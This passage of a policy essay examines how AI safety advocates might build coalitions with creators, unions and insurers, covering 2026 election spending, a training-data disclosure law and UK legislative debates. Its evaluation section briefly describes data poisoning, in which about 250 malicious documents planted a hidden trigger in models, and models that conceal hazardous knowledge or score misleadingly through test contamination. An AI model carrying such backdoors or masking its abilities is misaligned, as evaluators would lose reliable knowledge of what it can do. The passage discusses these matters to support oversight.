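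- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one federal rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.
- Public First wants binding rules for advanced AI and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40m to its affiliated nonprofit.
- Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attack candidates they see as too close to the AI industry. Their backers include technology workers and teachers' unions.

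Gage counted $27.9m in spending by the industry's side and $44.4m by the other two groups. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites another tracker that put the total at $79m. The industry's spending is hard to follow, partly because Leading the Future routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

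The most expensive contest came in June, when Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result changed little on policy for either group.

In November, Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, though Gage counts three of its races as competitive and Hashim only one. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Public First's Democrats, including Scott Wiener, won, but most of its Republicans lost.

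That last result is a reason not to give the money too much credit. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a national swing towards them would have helped Public First's Democrats and hurt its Republicans whatever it spent. Most of the ten defeated targets were also Republicans. Win rates can also mislead when a group backs favourites, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains. The largest cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

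The election may still change how legislators behave, because those who feared an expensive campaign against them have now seen one fail to protect the industry's candidates. That fear could return, since Leading the Future has more than $20m left and says it will be back in 2028.

Safety advocates' funding is less secure than the creators' dues. They depend heavily on Anthropic, which is subject to the laws they promote and prefers disclosure to detailed technical mandates. Public First would find it much harder to carry on without Anthropic than a trade union would without one rich member.

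### Which advantages safety advocates could still build

| Condition | Creators | Safety advocates | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right and courts | Can sue over copying, alone or as a class | Depend mainly on attorneys general | Lack |
| Identifiable losses | Known works and people, though often incomplete evidence | Some existing harms, but few identifiable victims of catastrophic risk | Mostly lack |
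| Members and dues | Established unions, trade bodies and collecting societies | A few union allies and several large donors | Could build |
| Well-known spokespeople | Musicians, actors and authors | Leading scientists, company employees and some actors | Have |
| A ministry that speaks for them | Culture ministers in Europe | A new office in New York and a federal task force | Could build |
| A favourable default | Yes in Britain, no in the EU, disputed in the US | Yes where a state safety law exists, no elsewhere | Have in part |

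## Which partners could safety advocates recruit, and at what price?

Safety advocates have few members and no ministry to speak for them, but they could work with organisations that have a large membership or a ministry's support. Those organisations will want something in return, and some will leave the coalition once they get it.

### When mixed coalitions win

Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) argues that groups lobbying for poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform made up for their lack of resources by working with very different organisations. They chose their partners issue by issue. Working together let them pool their resources and show politicians that a demand had broad support.

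One such issue was the "family cap", which would have denied extra money to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Liberal groups thought it would make children poorer, and anti-abortion groups feared it would lead to more abortions. The Senate dropped the cap, and the final law left the decision to the states. But the liberal groups failed to stop the law itself, which ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families.

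*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Coalitions with a wider mix of interests were significantly more successful on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less successful on quiet issues. Junk's explanation is that when many groups are fighting over a decision, politicians worry more about whether it has broad support, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, members still have to negotiate with each other, but politicians give them less credit for agreeing.

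If this holds for AI, a varied coalition should help most in a public fight, such as the one over the ten-year moratorium, and less when a few specialists are drafting a technical code.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) is a reason not to apply that rule too strictly. Dwidar studied comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed by US agencies, many of which probably attracted little public attention. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Officials who have to justify a rule may care more about the range of knowledge in a coalition than about which party its members support. Dwidar's later book, which draws on 1,700 coalitions, similarly concludes that partnerships help only when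 their members have different specialties and they are organised to learn and adapt (Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*).

A coalition also has to get its members to do some work. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its make-up as a sign that it will win. A conservative partner could therefore help a safety group even if it brought few votes itself.

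None of these studies was about AI. They also can't fully separate cause from effect, because a popular proposal attracts varied supporters and would probably have done well without some of them.

### What each partner would want

The ratings in the last column are judgements based on what these groups have done so far and what they stand to gain.

| Partner | Stake | Organisation | What it would want | Risk of leaving |
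|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Income, and control of works and likenesses | Strong | Lists of works, licences, replica rights | High |
| Other unions | Jobs and conditions at work | Strong | Limits on automation, help for displaced workers | Medium |
| Child-safety groups | Harm from chatbots and deepfakes | Strong | Age limits and liability | High |
| Opponents of data centres | Bills, water and noise | Strong locally | Power to refuse a site | High |
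| Insurers | Claims after accidents and attacks | Strong, with few firms | Incident data and clear liability | Medium |
| Security officials | Cyberattacks and weapons | Inside government | Early access to models, and secrecy | Low on testing, high on publication |
| AI companies that favour some rules | Public trust, and rules their rivals must also follow | Strong | Light and uniform duties | High if a rule becomes costly |

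Creators are likely to leave the coalition if a bill exempts the laws that protect them, and individual creative companies may lose interest after signing licensing deals. Unions in other industries look steadier, because no obvious exemption would satisfy a federation whose members range from nurses to lorry drivers. But they would expect safety groups to support limits on automation, which employers would oppose much more strongly than they would oppose incident reporting.

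Child-safety groups can name victims, but governments can satisfy them comparatively easily. To show that he took AI's dangers seriously, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and a social media ban for under-16s (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), neither of which requires anyone to test a frontier model.

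Opponents of data centres have been winning local ballots, but they succeed even if a developer moves its project to the next county and trains an equally capable model there. Safety groups that joined them would also annoy construction unions and officials who want more computing power in their own country.

Insurers are the least explored option. They have a history of lobbying for safety rules because they pay for accidents. When the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in American cars, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified its decision. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks has a similar interest in knowing what AI models can do. It would want incident reports detailed enough to set a price, which is more detail than California makes public. But insurers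 can write policies that exclude AI, an option they lacked with cars, and safer models would then save them nothing. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to write such exclusions.

Security officials have recently become more outspoken. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Ministers can't easily dismiss the head of an intelligence service as an enemy of technology. The drawback of working with intelligence agencies is their secrecy. An agency that learns of a model's new hacking ability may prefer to study or use it quietly, while a campaign group would want the public to know.

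AI companies bring money and technical credibility. So far they have backed disclosure and, in Illinois, audits. But nobody knows whether any of them would support a regulator that could block a release worth billions of dollars.

### One disclosure law for two purposes

The most natural joint demand for creators and safety advocates is a duty to disclose training data. In *written evidence (AIC0001)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in December 2025, the UK's Creative Rights in AI Coalition noted that transparency also matters for AI safety testing and for keeping illegal and harmful content out of training. The coalition suggested that the government could consider these issues together, perhaps in a future AI bill.

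The remark is one sentence in five pages. The coalition also said the government should first rule out a commercial text and data mining exception, and could then consider transparency. A safety group that joined on those terms would back a position on copyright before it got anything for itself.

The two sides' needs overlap only partly. The coalition wants to know which individual works developers used and how they scraped them. It wants this information for the original training, later fine-tuning and web page lookups. It rejects the EU's summary as too vague to show whether a developer used a particular work.

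A safety evaluator, somebody who tests what a model can do and how it behaves, would use training data for at least three purposes.

- Finding hazardous content. If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and have learned not to share it. The second kind of model is more dangerous if someone removes its safeguards or steals its weights.
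- Detecting test contamination. A model that has seen the questions in training will do better than it deserves. Suppose it has seen 40 of a test's 200 questions, gets all of those right, and gets half of the other 160 right. It scores 60%, when its real level is 50%. In a test of dangerous abilities this would exaggerate the danger. In a test of good behaviour it would exaggerate the model's safety, which is worse.
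- Checking provenance, or where the data came from and who could have tampered with it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. A list of the most-scraped websites would not reveal 250 documents.

A joint law could require every developer offering a general-purpose model in the country to keep one record for each dataset. It would show where the data came from, when and how the developer got it, and what the developer filtered out. It would also hold a digital fingerprint of each item. Access would depend on who was asking:

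1. The public would see a summary of the sources and crawlers.
2. A rights holder could submit a work and learn whether the developer had used it and how it had obtained the copy.
3. A government evaluator could search the whole record in confidence before the model's release.

Such a record would serve both sides in some respects. A novelist who submits her book and an evaluator who submits a set of test questions are both checking whether the data contains something they already have. The novelist also wants to know whether her book came from a pirate library, and the evaluator wants to know whether a dataset came from an untrustworthy source. Confidential access would also answer part of the developers' complaint about trade secrets.

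Hazardous content is harder to find with fingerprints, because a fingerprint can only find copies of something the searcher already has, and no evaluator has a copy of every dangerous document. The evaluator would need to search the text itself. The law also could not make the results public, since a list of the most useful papers on pathogens would help people who want to misuse them.

The two sides would also disagree about licensed works. Creators could accept an exemption for them, like the one in Lord Berkeley's amendment, because it rewards developers for buying licences. The exemption would be a serious gap for evaluators, because a developer could license a publisher's entire chemistry list and never have to mention it. Evaluators also need to know about text generated by other AI models, which may have no copyright owner.

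Authors and safety advocates may want opposite things done with training files. Anthropic promised in its settlement with authors to destroy its pirated books. After a serious accident, investigators might want to examine exactly what the model was trained on, so they would want the developer to keep everything. A law could let a developer keep such files for investigators only, but authors might reasonably object that the developer still held stolen copies.

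Even with a perfect record of a model's training data, an evaluator could learn only a limited amount about its abilities, because a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer or find missing information on the web. Testing the model is more direct, so safety advocates should want access to models more than access to datasets. If they help creators get a disclosure duty, they would be wise to insist that the same bill include powers to test models, because creators would have little reason to support a second bill.

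### "Currently illegal"

Relying on copyright can give a government a reason not to legislate on AI safety, and the clearest example comes from Britain. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Narayan said that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his two reasons: the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" because of copyright. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

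Creators had campaigned to keep copyright law as it was. A minister was now using that law as a reason not to pass a different law, although the creators had not asked him to.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may legally train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed, though getting licences for enough text is difficult and expensive. Training without permission may infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright owners normally enforce their rights by suing, so the developer risks having to pay damages if an owner finds out, can afford a lawyer and wins.

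The law is also less settled than Narayan implied. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, knew of no leading British case on training AI on copyrighted works. *Getty Images v Stability AI* came closest, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

The main weakness of copyright as a safety measure is that it restricts where a company trains a model more than what the model can do. Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Leeds. A criminal there can get the same help with a cyberattack as if the company had trained the model in Leeds. Since the large developers train their main models abroad, the supposed ban covers almost none of the models people in Britain use.

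DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* describes Lumen Sovereign, a model that Cosine trained entirely in Britain on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. It is billed as the country's first sovereign frontier model. "Frontier" may overstate what the model can do, but if the description is fair, Cosine has already done what the minister called illegal.

Parliament could try to extend copyright to models trained abroad, as the Creative Rights in AI Coalition wants. Shemtov argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* that the UK should resist this. Even if the extension worked, developers would respond by buying licences or keeping their models out of Britain. Paying for training data would not make a model less able to write malicious software.

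Narayan's other reason, that the UK has only about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, is temporary. Breese notes that his own colleagues had estimated 1.6 gigawatts two years earlier and that official projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3. The government wants that growth and has twice proposed the copyright exception that would remove the legal obstacle. If copyright were Britain's protection against superintelligence, a decision about royalties could remove that protection.

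### Where British legislation stands

Buyers said that Britain has sector-specific laws, such as those on medical devices, but "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". A Commons committee reached the same conclusion on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The report lists ten gaps in the law, and even perfect enforcement of copyright would not close any of them. For example, nobody has a statutory power to get access to a model, make a developer report an incident or stop a release.

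Others in Parliament want legislation too. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That month Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposed the bill, and backbench bills rarely become law without government help.

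Ministers' own position has varied. Two weeks after the conference, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that later that October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would partly fill the committee's second gap, though a power to test is weaker than a duty on every developer to have its models tested.

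On 30 November Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach while the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists independent checks and prompt incident reports among the compact's aims. Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that dedicated British legislation would have to wait for the agreement.

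Then on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He opposed making pre-release testing a legal duty and feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models. Constantin reports that officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created.

Creators had already heard nearly the same argument about licences for models trained abroad. This gives creators and safety advocates a stronger common interest than copyright does. Both want Britain to set conditions for AI services sold there, wherever the companies train their models. Baroness Kidron drafted her transparency duty to work this way, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set such terms. Both campaigns would benefit from evidence that companies would accept British conditions rather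 than abandon British customers, and they could share the cost of producing it.

### Broad or narrow

People who want AI safety rules disagree about how broad their agenda should be. Some want a large alliance around jobs, copyright, children and catastrophic risk, while others want to focus on severe dangers and a few specific remedies.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) gives a reason beyond tactics for a broad coalition, which is that the loss of work is itself a safety problem. People influence society partly because it needs their labour, so a society that stops needing it may become less responsive to them. The paper recommends support for displaced workers, and collective licensing with royalties for the creators whose work trains AI. It also recommends involving many kinds of people in policymaking, so that AI companies cannot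 capture it.

On this view, creators and unions already belong in the safety movement. They would also help politically. A campaign about pandemics and runaway AI already has experts, and unions would add members in every constituency who will still be paying dues after a bill fails. A broad alliance can also draw attention to a subject that would otherwise be debated only among specialists, where companies have the advantage.

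Those who prefer a narrow agenda worry that each new demand will lose votes. Suppose a bill to require testing has 45 reliable votes in a chamber of 100, and eight conservatives will support it because it is modest. It passes with 53. If its sponsors add compulsory payment for training data to win creators' support, they might gain three votes but lose all eight conservatives, and the bill would fail with 48.

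Taking up unrelated demands could also make safety advocates less credible. A researcher who says that a model could help make a weapon is more persuasive if she isn't also asking for royalties. Opponents already accuse safety advocates of exaggerating dangers to serve other aims, and such demands would strengthen that accusation. A safety group that campaigned for compulsory licensing would also be fighting Anthropic, which wants a copyright exception but is one of the few large companies to have supported safety laws. Testers need good relations with developers even more, as long as the AI Security Institute can see new models only with companies' permission.

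But if companies can withdraw access whenever a government displeases them, the government also has a strong reason to make access a legal duty, which will probably take a lot of political support. The Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when official and company assessments differ.

Research on lobbying supports a middle course, with a broad coalition for the public fight over whether to have a law and a smaller group to work out what the law should require. The advocates for the poor in Phinney's study did much the same when they chose partners issue by issue. A safety group could join creators in opposing a law that overrides state laws, support them on disclosure where a bill's text helps both groups, and take no position on whether training needs a licence. It would have to state these positions at the start, because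 creators who had already phoned senators on its behalf would understandably be annoyed to learn later that it was neutral on the issue they cared about most.
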